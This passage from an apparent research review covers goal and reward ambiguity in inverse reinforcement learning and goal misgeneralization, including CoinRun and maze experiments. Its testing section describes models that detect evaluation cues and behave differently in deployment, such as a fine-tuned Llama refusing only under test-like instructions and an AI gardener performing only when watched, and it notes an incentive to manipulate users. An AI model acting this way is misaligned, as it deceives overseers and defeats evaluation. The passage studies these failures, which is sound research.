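We can exclude many goals by assuming only that an agent does better, by its own reward, than it would by acting at random. This rules out a goal for which all policies are equally good, and one that penalizes everything the agent does. It also rules out the reversed goal whenever the agent does better than chance at the true one. But it doesn't rule out the goal of doing exactly what the agent does. To exclude that goal, we have to assume something about which actions are mistakes.

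Psychology can supply such assumptions. Skalse and Abate point to research suggesting that people discount *hyperbolically*: a reward loses value quickly over the first days of waiting and more slowly after that. Suppose a reward t days away is worth 1/(1 + 0.2t) of its full value. A person will take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, which is worth about £92 to them now. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, they are worth about £14.29 and £15.28 now, so the person prefers to wait for the £110. When the 30 days are up, they will change their mind. An observer who assumes a constant discount rate must explain one of these choices as an error or a change of goal, whereas one who assumes hyperbolic discounting can explain both by a desire for money.

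Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. They also cite a 2019 attempt that learned the planner from data in a separate step from the reward and ran into significant practical difficulties. They doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

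The choice of assumption matters especially when an AI system can influence the person it is learning from. If an advertisement leads someone to buy a product, it may have informed them of something they like or manipulated them. A different pair of planner and reward describes each case, and both pairs predict the purchase. If the advertisement informed the person, the planner is rational and the reward includes the product. If it manipulated them, the reward leaves the product out, and the planner stops optimizing for that reward once the person sees the advertisement.

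Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system unsure which pair is right may have a reason to manipulate the person. It could pick a goal that is very easy to satisfy, make the person pursue it, and count on the small probability that this was what they wanted all along. This is worthwhile for the system if the easy goal yields enough reward and pursuing it does little damage to the more probable goal.

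### Beliefs that compensate for values

Attributing different beliefs to an agent can also reverse the goal we infer from its behavior. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold beats hers, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want Bob's money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Calling is sensible in both cases, given what she believes.

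The general form of this exchange is simple. Suppose an agent gives each state s of the world a probability P(s), and U(s) is the utility of some bet in that state. The agent prefers bets with a higher expected utility, the sum of P(s)U(s). Now replace P with any other probabilities Q that are zero only where P is, and multiply the utility in each state by P(s)/Q(s). Every term in the sum becomes

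Q(s) × U(s) × P(s)/Q(s) = P(s)U(s),

so every bet has the same expected utility as before.

For example, if P is (0.5, 0.5) and Q is (0.25, 0.75), the multipliers P/Q are 2 in the first state and 2/3 in the second.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Bet A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Bet B | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Second agent's probabilities | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
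| Bet A | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Bet B | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The second agent thinks state 1 is less likely than the first agent does, but cares more about what happens there. We can't tell the agents apart from their choices between bets on these two states.

Giving both agents new evidence doesn't help tell them apart either. Suppose they see a test result that has a probability of 0.2 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the first agent's probabilities become (0.2, 0.8), making the bets worth 2 and 4.8. The second agent's become (1/13, 12/13), making the bets worth about 1.54 and 3.69. Both agents switch to bet B, and the ratio between the two bets' values is the same for each agent.

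The statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state, and one might object on that basis that the second agent's utilities are contrived. The assumption makes probabilities unique in his theory, but only relative to a choice of which prizes count as constant, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pointed out in their 1990 paper *State-Dependent Utilities*. They illustrated this with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state.

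Suppose one bet pays 10 dollars in state 1 and another pays 6 dollars in state 2, and a pound is worth one dollar in state 1 and three in state 2. An observer who treats dollars as having constant value will attribute the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) to the agent, which gives the bets expected values of 5 and 3 dollars. In pounds, the same bets pay 10 and 2. An observer who treats pounds as having constant value will attribute the probabilities (0.25, 0.75), which gives expected values of 2.5 and 1.5 pounds, half the dollar figures. Neither observer needs utilities that depend on the state, and they will agree about every choice the agent makes.

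Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane solve this by considering acts in which a separate random experiment settles both the prize and the state. If a wheel brings about state 1 with a known chance of 25 per cent, the first agent values bet A at 2.5 and bet B at 4.5 and chooses B, while the second values them at 5 and 3 and chooses A. But a wheel can't set an exchange rate, so in most cases we could only ask the agent to imagine one that does.

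### Preferences between propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that avoids such imaginary gambles, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave it axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that in this theory people have preferences between propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", and keep their actual beliefs about how the world works. The value of the swim depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, the value of a swim with cramp depends on how likely they are to drown, and so on. There are no final outcomes whose value is independent of belief. If propositions A and B cannot both be true, then

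U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

where U is the *desirability* of a proposition.

In this theory, preferences do not always determine P and U. For suitable numbers a, b, c and d, the following probabilities and desirabilities represent the same preferences:

P′(X) = P(X)(cU(X) + d)

U′(X) = (aU(X) + b) / (cU(X) + d).

This is a *fractional linear transformation*. There are three conditions:

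- ad − bc > 0, which preserves the order of preference.
- cU(X) + d > 0 for every possible proposition X, which keeps probabilities positive.
- cU(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true, which keeps the total probability at 1.

Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* calls the product P(X)U(X) the value of X. We can draw each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is its probability and whose vertical coordinate is its value, so that its slope is its desirability. Joining two incompatible propositions with "or" adds their arrows, because both their probabilities and their values add. Under the transformation, the new probability is c times the old value plus d times the old probability, and the new value is a times the old value plus b times the old probability. The transformation works because it redraws the axes and leaves the arrows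 in the same order of slope.

For example, suppose someone is equally likely to carry an umbrella or leave it at home, and the chance of rain is 50 per cent either way. Take a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.2.

| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry, rain | 0.25 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Carry, dry | 0.25 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Leave, rain | 0.25 | −4 | 0.05 | −20 |
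| Leave, dry | 0.25 | 2 | 0.35 | 1.43 |

Carrying the umbrella has a desirability of 1 in the original version and 0.83 in the new one. Leaving it at home has a desirability of −1 in the original and −1.25 in the new one, so the person should carry it in both. But in the new version they hate getting wet five times as much, and they think the chance of rain is only 12.5 per cent if they leave the umbrella at home. This belief is strange, since leaving an umbrella behind doesn't normally indicate dry weather, but we can't rule it out from the person's preferences between propositions.

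This exchange is much more limited than the one between P and Q. With a hundred states, Q has 99 free numbers, while this exchange has only one, c, besides the usual choice of a zero and a unit for utility. In the umbrella example, c must lie between −0.5 and 0.25 to keep every probability positive. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0. Bolker shows that preferences satisfying his axioms either determine the probabilities uniquely or leave them free to vary only through c.

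Equally desirable propositions also keep their relative probabilities, as the two "carry" rows do. Broome describes how to test from preferences whether two such propositions are equally probable. If A and B are equally desirable, and C is incompatible with both and differs from them in desirability, then "A or C" and "B or C" are equally desirable exactly when A and B are equally probable. One of the axioms, *impartiality*, requires this test to give the same answer for every such C.

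One response to the remaining freedom is that probability and utility have no meaning separately, and only the preferences they jointly represent are meaningful. Joyce (1999) disagrees, and argues in connection with Bolker's theorem that we should not try to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of preference. If beliefs are a separate source of evidence, a small amount of that evidence may be enough to remove the freedom. In the example, learning that the person thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely if they leave the umbrella at home implies that c is 0.

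Preferences may also change as people work out what they care about. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to agents who refine their values, and prove that doing so benefits them in a way similar to gaining information. This creates another ambiguity for an observer, because someone who starts carrying an umbrella may have learned about the weather or about how much they mind getting wet.

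### Estimating beliefs and preferences together

Economists who study choices over time want to recover both beliefs and preferences so they can predict what people would do under a new policy. In the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of values the data supply. The unknowns are a discount factor, the rewards, and the agent's beliefs about how each action changes the state. With 10 states and two actions, their formula gives 211 unknown numbers, while the agent's policy supplies only 10.

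The usual solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate the beliefs from what actually happens, leaving only the rewards to infer. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption, and add that it is also implicit in newer "model-free" methods, which learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating beliefs.

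When the reward is known, one can solve for the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers care only about winning the game. This assumption, along with some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, let them infer how servers believe serve direction affects their chances. They concluded that the servers' suboptimal play came from distorted beliefs.

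Beliefs, goals and rationality can each explain the same choice. Suppose a server would win more points by serving wide but keeps serving down the middle. The server may underrate wide serves, may dislike them for reasons unrelated to winning, or may know that they are better and fail to act on it. Anderson and colleagues assume the second explanation is false. That assumption is reasonable for professionals in a match but would be much harder to justify for someone choosing a career or a diet.

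Other researchers try to infer several of these things at once. Rawat and Rust describe psychological models that treat a person as planning rationally on beliefs that may be false, and infer both the beliefs and the desires. They also describe a model of *rational inattention*, in which learning about the state takes effort, so a person may choose badly because learning more was not worth the effort. This model infers how much effort information takes, along with the reward. Each of these approaches infers the extra quantities by assuming a particular kind of planner.

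Rawat and Rust conclude that unique answers require strong prior assumptions about rewards and beliefs, and that these assumptions are hard to verify. They cite AlphaZero, which can beat any human at chess, as evidence that people are not perfect optimizers. Yet they find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality, or on telling whether such agents choose badly because they can't optimize or because their beliefs are irrational.

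## When equivalent goals come apart, and why tests miss it

A tie between two goals matters only if it affects what a system does. For example, potential shaping is harmless in the environment that produced the data, and confusing a door with lava is harmless in a task where the two are interchangeable.

If two goals have the same optimal policies in every situation a system will meet, which one the system has generally doesn't matter. Harm requires the optimal policies to match in training but differ in deployment. For example, the instruction to keep the storeroom locked has a symmetry that swaps the two rooms, but the building lacks this symmetry if only one room contains anything worth stealing. A *distinguishing situation* is one in which two goals that have agreed so far have different optimal actions.

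### The ambiguity lemma

Friedl and colleagues prove that harm of this kind is possible under goal–environment ambiguity, where the training objective U and some unintended objective W have the same optimal policies under every training condition. Let S be the set of training conditions. W *substantially diverges* from U if there is some condition, inside or outside S, under which every policy that is optimal for W does very badly by U. According to their Lemma 1, a training strategy that may output any agent that is optimal for U throughout S may then output one that pursues W under new conditions and does very badly by U. The proof constructs such an agent:

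1. Take an agent that is optimal for W under all conditions, inside and outside training.
2. Under the training conditions, whatever is optimal for W is also optimal for U. The agent is therefore optimal for U throughout S, and the strategy may output it.
3. Since W substantially diverges from U, there is a condition under which the agent does very badly by U. This condition must lie outside S, because the agent is optimal for U everywhere in S.

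Step 2 uses only half of the definition of ambiguity, namely that every policy optimal for W is also optimal for U. The reverse need not hold. Suppose two routes to a coin are equally quick, and U rewards either route while W rewards only the upper one. U and W then have different optimal policies, but an agent that pursues W still gets the maximum score in training. The lemma therefore covers more cases than its statement suggests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same weaker condition when they call a level non-distinguishing.

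### Can training really output any capable agent?

The proof is short because the premise is strong. In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues explain that a training strategy is *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. On this reading, the lemma means that developers who know only that an agent did well in training cannot rule out that it has the wrong goal. This is hard to dispute, but it gives no reason to expect that it does.

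Friedl and colleagues give an example of a strategy that is not indifferent because it keeps training until the agent reaches some level of capability, so it will not output an agent below that level. But it may still be indifferent between two agents that both reach the level and have different goals, so demanding better performance on the same tasks does not stop the lemma from applying.

Training must favour some of the agents that fit over others, so the premise can't mean that it picks among them at random. Suppose ten new levels have the coin on the left and the wall on the right. An agent can go left or right in each, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of behaviour. Only two of these pursue one goal consistently: always going left to the coin, and always going right. If training picked a pattern at random, hardly any agent would follow either of them, and the typical failure would be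 incoherence. But the CoinRun agents mostly ran to the end of the level, so training favoured a coherent goal, though the wrong one.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much developers can know in advance about what training favours, by using how an agent was trained to predict its behaviour in environments it has never encountered. The study covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests the agents from each in more than 250 new environments. The better such predictions become, the less developers have to rely on Lemma 1, though the prediction may be that the agent will misgeneralize.

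### Using a learned reward in a new environment

A learned reward can fail in the same way when someone uses it outside the environment it came from. In the example with states A and B, the rewards for going left, going right and leaving B were 1, 0 and 2, and shaping changed them to 1, 4.5 and −3. Suppose a learner learns the shaped rewards and stores them by state and action, so that 4.5 is the reward for going right from A, wherever that leads. Then someone changes the environment so that going right ends the episode at once.

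| | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Old environment, true reward | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Old environment, learned reward | 1 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3) = 1.8 |
| New environment, true reward | 1 | 0 |
| New environment, learned reward | 1 | 4.5 |

An agent trained on the learned reward will go right and get no true reward. In the old environment, the low reward for leaving B cancelled the bonus for going right. In the new one, the agent never reaches B, so it keeps the bonus. The same mistake occurs whenever the potential of B is above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because the learned reward for going right is 0.9 times that potential.

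If the learner had also stored its rewards by next state, 4.5 would apply only to moves from A to B. The shaping formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 for a move from A straight to the end, which is correct. But that move was impossible in the old environment, so a learner could have assigned it any reward.

Successor redistribution causes trouble even when every move was possible in training. Suppose an action has two outcomes that are equally likely. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives 3 for the first and −1 for the second. Both have an expected reward of 1, so an agent that maximizes its expected return behaves the same way under either. Now let the probabilities change to 0.1 and 0.9. The expected rewards become

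0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.6.

If the alternative is to do nothing for a reward of 0, one agent should take the action and the other should not.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen to any degree. Let R₁ be any reward function, let τ₁ and τ₂ be any two sets of transition probabilities for the same states and actions, and let L be any function that gives a number for each state and action. Then there is a reward function R₂ such that

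- under τ₁, R₂ has the same expected immediate reward as R₁ for every action in every state
- under τ₂, the expected immediate reward of R₂ is L(s, a) for every state s and action a whose transition probabilities differ between τ₁ and τ₂.

To prove this, we solve two equations for each such state and action. In the example, the rewards x and y must satisfy x + y = 2 to keep the old average at 1, and 0.1x + 0.9y = L to make the new average L. For L = 100, the solution is x = −122.75 and y = 124.75. There is always a solution, because two different probability distributions give two independent equations.

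The theorem applies to any data that we could compute from the best expected return after each action, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. No amount of such data can guarantee that the learned reward will be right in an environment with different transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues mention the common case of training in a simulation whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's.

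A slight difference in probabilities is less worrying than the theorem may suggest, though, because it has a large effect only when rewards are extreme. If the new probabilities were 0.49 and 0.51, an expected reward of −0.6 would require rewards of 81 and −79. If all rewards were between −3 and 3, the expected reward could fall only from 1 to 0.96. The theorem doesn't limit the size of rewards. An engineer who can justify such a limit has some protection against small changes, although small errors can still add up over a long task.

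The theorem also does not apply if the learner's rewards can depend only on the state and action, but the learned reward can still be wrong. If the true rewards are 3 and −1, the learner will store their average of 1, which is wrong at the new odds. Skalse and colleagues point out that restricting rewards in this way assumes that the true reward has the same form, which may not be justified. The restriction also does not remove potential shaping from environments without chance, where the state and action already determine the next state, which is why the learner could store the 4.5 in the A–B example.

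### What "undetectable" means

Tests in the old environment would not reveal any of these mistakes, but a single trial in the new one might. A wrong goal is *undetectable* by a set of tests if a system with that goal would produce the same probability distribution of results on those tests as a system with the right goal.

Suppose an examiner uses a rule to decide from test results whether to flag a system as having the wrong goal. If the results have the same distribution under both goals, the rule flags both systems with the same probability. An examiner who wrongly flags 5 per cent of systems with the right goal will therefore catch exactly 5 per cent of systems with the wrong one. A stricter rule catches more, but it raises the false alarm rate by the same amount. If the distributions differ slightly, so that the probability of any set of results differs by at most 2 percentage points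 between the two goals, an examiner with a 5 per cent false alarm rate can catch at most 7 per cent of systems with the wrong goal.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this idea to the evaluation of language models. Two hypotheses about a model's values are *normatively indistinguishable* if they predict the same distribution of results in an evaluation. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

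- The evaluation covers a finite set of interactions.
- A model can respond to signals that correlate with being in an evaluation.
- Some pair of hypotheses predicts the same behaviour on everything the evaluation covers and different behaviour elsewhere.

Therefore, no test based on this evaluation can distinguish the two hypotheses. The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result. The second assumption is more interesting because it covers tests that copy real tasks exactly. A model that can detect any difference in context can behave differently on the same task. It does not have to recognize the test as a test, because any cue correlated with testing is enough.

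Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much such a cue can change a model's behaviour. Let I be the *mutual information*, in natural units, between what the model observes and whether it is in a test or in deployment, assuming both are equally likely. Then the probability of any behaviour can differ between tests and deployment by at most √(2I). For example, if the only difference is a phrase that appears in 55 per cent of tests and 45 per cent of real conversations, I is about 0.005 and the probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If I is 0, the model must behave the same way in both. But I depends on everything the model observes, so tests with unusual tasks or formats can easily make it large.

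Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulation in which an agent has to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half of the time in deployment. One agent always avoids lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 simulated test episodes, the careful agent failed in 0.009 per cent of episodes and the other in 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the careful agent failed in 0.024 per cent and the other in 48 per cent. Santos-Grueiro wrote the agents' rules by hand, so the simulation shows that such a gap between test and deployment results is possible, but not how often training produces such agents.

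Santos-Grueiro then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a label for refusing when its instructions indicated an evaluation and a label for complying when they indicated deployment. It made no errors on new requests as long as the instructions were worded as in training. When Santos-Grueiro rephrased the instructions, it output the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. In the 1,440 cases where the rephrased instructions were meant to indicate deployment, it output the label for complying just once. A tester who guessed at the deployment instructions without knowing their exact wording would therefore almost never have seen the model output that label.

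### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even if tests could establish a system's goal, they might not show what it will do, because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about a *grounded* agent, which maximizes a known utility and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in training. The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

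In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Two in five patients have one level of blood pressure, and the rest have another. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that puts everyone at the first level. It knows how patients who were already at that level respond, but its beliefs about how the rest will respond could be quite different without changing anything it did in training.

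| Out of five patients | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The two already at that level | 1 | 2 |
| The other three, according to one model | 0 | 2 |
| The other three, according to another model | 3 | 0 |
| All five, according to the first model | 1 | 4 |
| All five, according to the second model | 4 | 2 |

An AI that believes the first model will choose treatment 1, and one that believes the second will choose treatment 0. Without any data, the difference between the treatments' recovery rates could be anything from −1 to 1. The training data narrow this range a little. At worst, treatment 1 helps none of the other three patients and treatment 0 helps all of them, so treatment 1's recovery rate is 0.4 lower. At best, it is 0.8 higher.

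Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out a decision. In a case like this one, where the treatment does not affect blood pressure, the condition can hold only if more than half of the patients in training already had the blood pressure that the drug imposes. Suppose nine in ten did, and among them everyone given treatment 1 recovered and no one given treatment 0 did. Then at least 90 per cent of the new patients will recover with treatment 1 and at most 10 per cent with treatment 0, however the remaining tenth respond. So behaviour in training is a good guide to behaviour in a new environment that resembles most of the training data.

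Data from several environments narrow the range further. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients will change, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data were.

These results assume that the observer knows the AI's utility. If the AI has adopted some other measure of health, the observer can infer nothing about its choices elsewhere from its behaviour in training without assuming a connection between the two measures. Suppose that at least 90 per cent of patients who recover by the official measure also recover by the AI's. The worst case for treatment 1 is then a disadvantage of 0.64 instead of 0.4. This bound is still informative, but it relies on an assumption about the AI's goal, which is what the tester wanted to find out.

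### What a tester has to know

The obvious reply is to use more varied tests. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as scientists study animals, by changing their environments and observing how they respond, instead of relying on scores. They cite Raffin and colleagues, who compared learned walking controllers with simple oscillators that ignore the robot's sensors. The two did about equally well on the usual benchmarks, but when the researchers added sensor noise, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillators kept working.

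The reply is correct that if two goals ever lead to different actions, some behavioural test can distinguish them. The tests in the examples above, which are moving the coin, closing off B and changing the odds, are easy to run, but the difficulty is in finding the right test.

One approach is to list the goals the system might have and design situations in which they would lead to different behaviour. This can take few tests. Suppose eight objects always stood together at the end of the training levels, and the agent is heading for one of them. A level with four objects on the left and four on the right eliminates half the candidates, so three levels are enough to identify the object. But if the agent is heading for a ninth object that nobody thought of, the three tests will probably identify the wrong object or none. The tester also has to know what the right behaviour would be. Friedl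 and colleagues give the example of an AI that checks code for errors too subtle for human engineers to find, so the engineers cannot tell from its answers whether it has passed.

The test must also resemble deployment closely enough that the system behaves as it would there. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, imagines two AI gardeners whose owners want natural-looking gardens of native plants. One has acquired a mistaken idea of beauty and plants imported tulips in hexagons. The other prefers grass, which is easier to maintain, but plants native flowers whenever its owner visits. As described, only one garden has tulips, so an occasional visitor could tell the two failures apart, although Young says they can look alike. To that visitor, however, the gardener that prefers grass would look exactly like one that wanted native flowers, and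 an examiner has to distinguish those two.

Young suggests evaluating systems at unpredictable times and in ways they cannot recognize. This lowers the mutual information I in Santos-Grueiro's bound. The gardener can't behave differently during visits if it has no clue that one is taking place. But the tester has to know which clues the system can use, and removing the obvious ones may leave others.

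A tester who cannot list the rival goals can instead test the system on a random sample of the situations it will meet in deployment. This takes many tests if few situations distinguish the goals. If one in 10,000 does, the tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of including one. The tester also has to know what deployment will be like. Random samples of driving under the original rule would never expose the self-driving car that reports pedestrians as red lights, because its mistake matters only once the rule gains an exception for emergencies.

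## Which goal trained agents pick when several fit

When two goals fit the training data equally well, a trained agent may still pursue only one of them. The data can't explain this if a symmetry maps one goal to the other and leaves the data unchanged. Such data doesn't change the odds between the goals, so equal prior probabilities give equal posterior probabilities. Only something that the symmetry changes can favour one goal. This could be the input encoding, the network's architecture, the optimizer, or the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in a training run.

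### Symmetric training, lopsided agents

The random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, can determine which goal the network learns. Consider a tiny network with one input for a coin and one for a wall, with weights a and b. Its output is the sum of the weights of the inputs present. In training, the coin and the wall always appear together and the correct output is 1, so the error is (a + b − 1)². The slope of this error is the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount. Weights that start at 0.3 and 0.1 end at 0.6 and 0.4, and weights that start at 0.1 and 0.3 end at 0.4 and 0.6. Both networks give the correct output in training, but the first responds more strongly to a coin alone than to a wall alone, and the second does the reverse. The two outcomes are equally likely if the two starting points are equally likely.

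*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves a general version of this for supervised learning. If the starting weights have a symmetric distribution, the training data are symmetric, and the architecture allows the mirror image of every network it allows, then the distribution of networks is symmetric at every point in training, although a single network usually isn't. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) had proved a similar result for infinitely wide networks. The condition on the architecture can fail, for example, when an image network's filters cover an asymmetric patch of pixels, because rotating a filter can then produce one that the architecture does not allow.

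Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) prove the corresponding result for networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights, in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Under mild conditions, a symmetric prior and a symmetric likelihood keep this distribution symmetric throughout training. They also prove that with enough data, an asymmetric prior no longer prevents the network from fitting the data as well as possible. But when several solutions fit equally well, the prior can still determine which one training finds.

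Reinforcement learning is more complicated because an agent's early choices affect what it experiences next, so a slight initial preference can reinforce itself. But if the environment and the agent's exploration are also symmetric, mirror-image training runs are still equally likely. Researchers can test for this symmetry by training many agents and varying only the random seed. If nearly all of them choose the same goal, something other than the seed is asymmetric.

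### What simplicity can decide

A simplicity prior favours goals with short descriptions. If the description language treats two symmetric goals alike, their descriptions are equally long and the prior favours neither. If the language has a short name for one and a long name for the other, the prior favours the first, but only because of how the language was designed.

Solomonoff prediction, which weights hypotheses by the lengths of the programs that produce them, has this problem in general. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that a string of zeros is simpler than zeros followed by ones on a "natural" computer, but more complex on a "gruesome" one. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), many people see the choice of computer as a main challenge for the theory. A common defence, that the predictions of all such priors converge as data accumulate, does not help when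 two goals tie, because the data never favour either goal.

Simplicity is a better guide to accidental ties, such as the one between the coin and the right-hand end in CoinRun, because the goals really are different and one can be simpler than the other. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, conjectures that training tends to find the simplest goal that works, because a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's weights and so more settings of the weights produce it. With three weights, for instance, constraining one leaves a plane of solutions, while constraining two leaves only a line.

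The post reports no experiments that test the conjecture. A commenter suggests that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more, which fits one of the post's examples. An agent that earned points for chopping trees first chopped whatever trees it found, and only later learned to stop when few were left to regrow.

"Simplest" has to mean simplest for the network. A goal that takes three words to describe in English may be hard to compute from pixels. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that even the choice of activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) can change how strongly a network favours simple solutions.

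### Coins, corners and keys

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, using CoinRun and several mazes. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels made agents much less likely to run past it in tests. Even agents that had only seen coins at the right-hand end missed the coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so it had some influence on them, as it does on the tiny network with weights 0.4 and 0.6.

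In one maze task, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agents still went to that corner when the cheese was later placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner often missed the cheese and so no longer fit the training as well as going to the cheese did.

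In a third task, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In tests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Some even tried to reach the keys displayed in their own inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn than opening chests because it gives more frequent feedback.

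These behaviours were consistent across several seeds, so an asymmetry in the tasks or the learners must have favoured them. The asymmetry isn't always easy to identify. In another maze task, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests. One possible explanation is that colour is simpler than shape for a network that reads pixels.

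### Colour, shape and the seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), training over 1,000 agents and testing them on more than 10 million episodes. They found that the original game shrank its images so much that the agents could not see the line in about half the levels and the gem in about a fifth, so they built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their seed, which changed both the starting weights and the training levels.

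They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. Most of these agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The agent's apparent preference for colour over shape may be a preference for one colour channel. Computers store images in separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. On a black background, an agent that relies on green can't detect a red line, so it heads for the yellow gem.

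Exchanging red and green leaves a yellow line unchanged, so the exchange is close to an exact symmetry, but the maze's textured backgrounds weren't equally red and green. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, about equal numbers of agents preferred each, though many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how they chose between a yellow gem and a red line.

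Some asymmetry remained, and agents that preferred red lines also navigated somewhat worse, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or the mouse. The channels also don't fully explain the agents' choices. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, which was visible only in the red channel. They too split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so training may have left the response to green undetermined, and the random seed may have determined it.

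Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a single agent sees only one sample from this distribution of preferences.

### Cheese on a dish

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a task in which two goals are almost exactly symmetric and the experimenter controls what breaks the symmetry. A mouse searches a maze containing a piece of cheese and a dish. It earns a reward only for reaching the cheese, but reaching either one ends the episode. In most training levels the cheese is on the dish, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" require the same behaviour.

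The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, one showing the walls, one the mouse, one the cheese, and D identical grids showing the dish. If D is 1, swapping the cheese grid with the dish grid changes nothing in these levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six copies of the dish grid in their main experiments to encourage the agents to rely on the dish.

The tiny network shows why extra copies might matter. With one input for the cheese, six for the dish and all weights starting at 0, every weight rises equally to 1/7. The network then outputs 0.14 for the cheese alone and 0.86 for the dish alone, although the training data contain nothing that favours the dish.

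The mice behaved similarly. With one dish grid, all the training methods did fairly well even when few training levels had the cheese and the dish in different places. With more dish grids, agents became much more likely to go to the dish if they were trained with *domain randomization*, the standard method of drawing training levels from a fixed distribution.

With six dish grids, domain randomization led to the intended goal if at least about 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. Two other tasks, one with cheese usually in a corner and one with keys and chests, required about 10 per cent. The 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not enough for every task.

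Rare levels have little effect partly because they contribute little to each training step. Suppose one example in 1,000 shows our two-input network only one object, half the time the coin (correct output 1) and half the time the wall (correct output 0). The error in the sum of the weights then shrinks about 4,000 times as fast as the error in their difference. The network will eventually learn to ignore the wall, but it will look fully trained long before that.

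Longer training helped the mouse agents a little. When one level in 1,000 separated the cheese from the dish, agents gradually stopped going to the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization achieved less than most of the alternative methods did in 200 million.

### Choosing levels by regret

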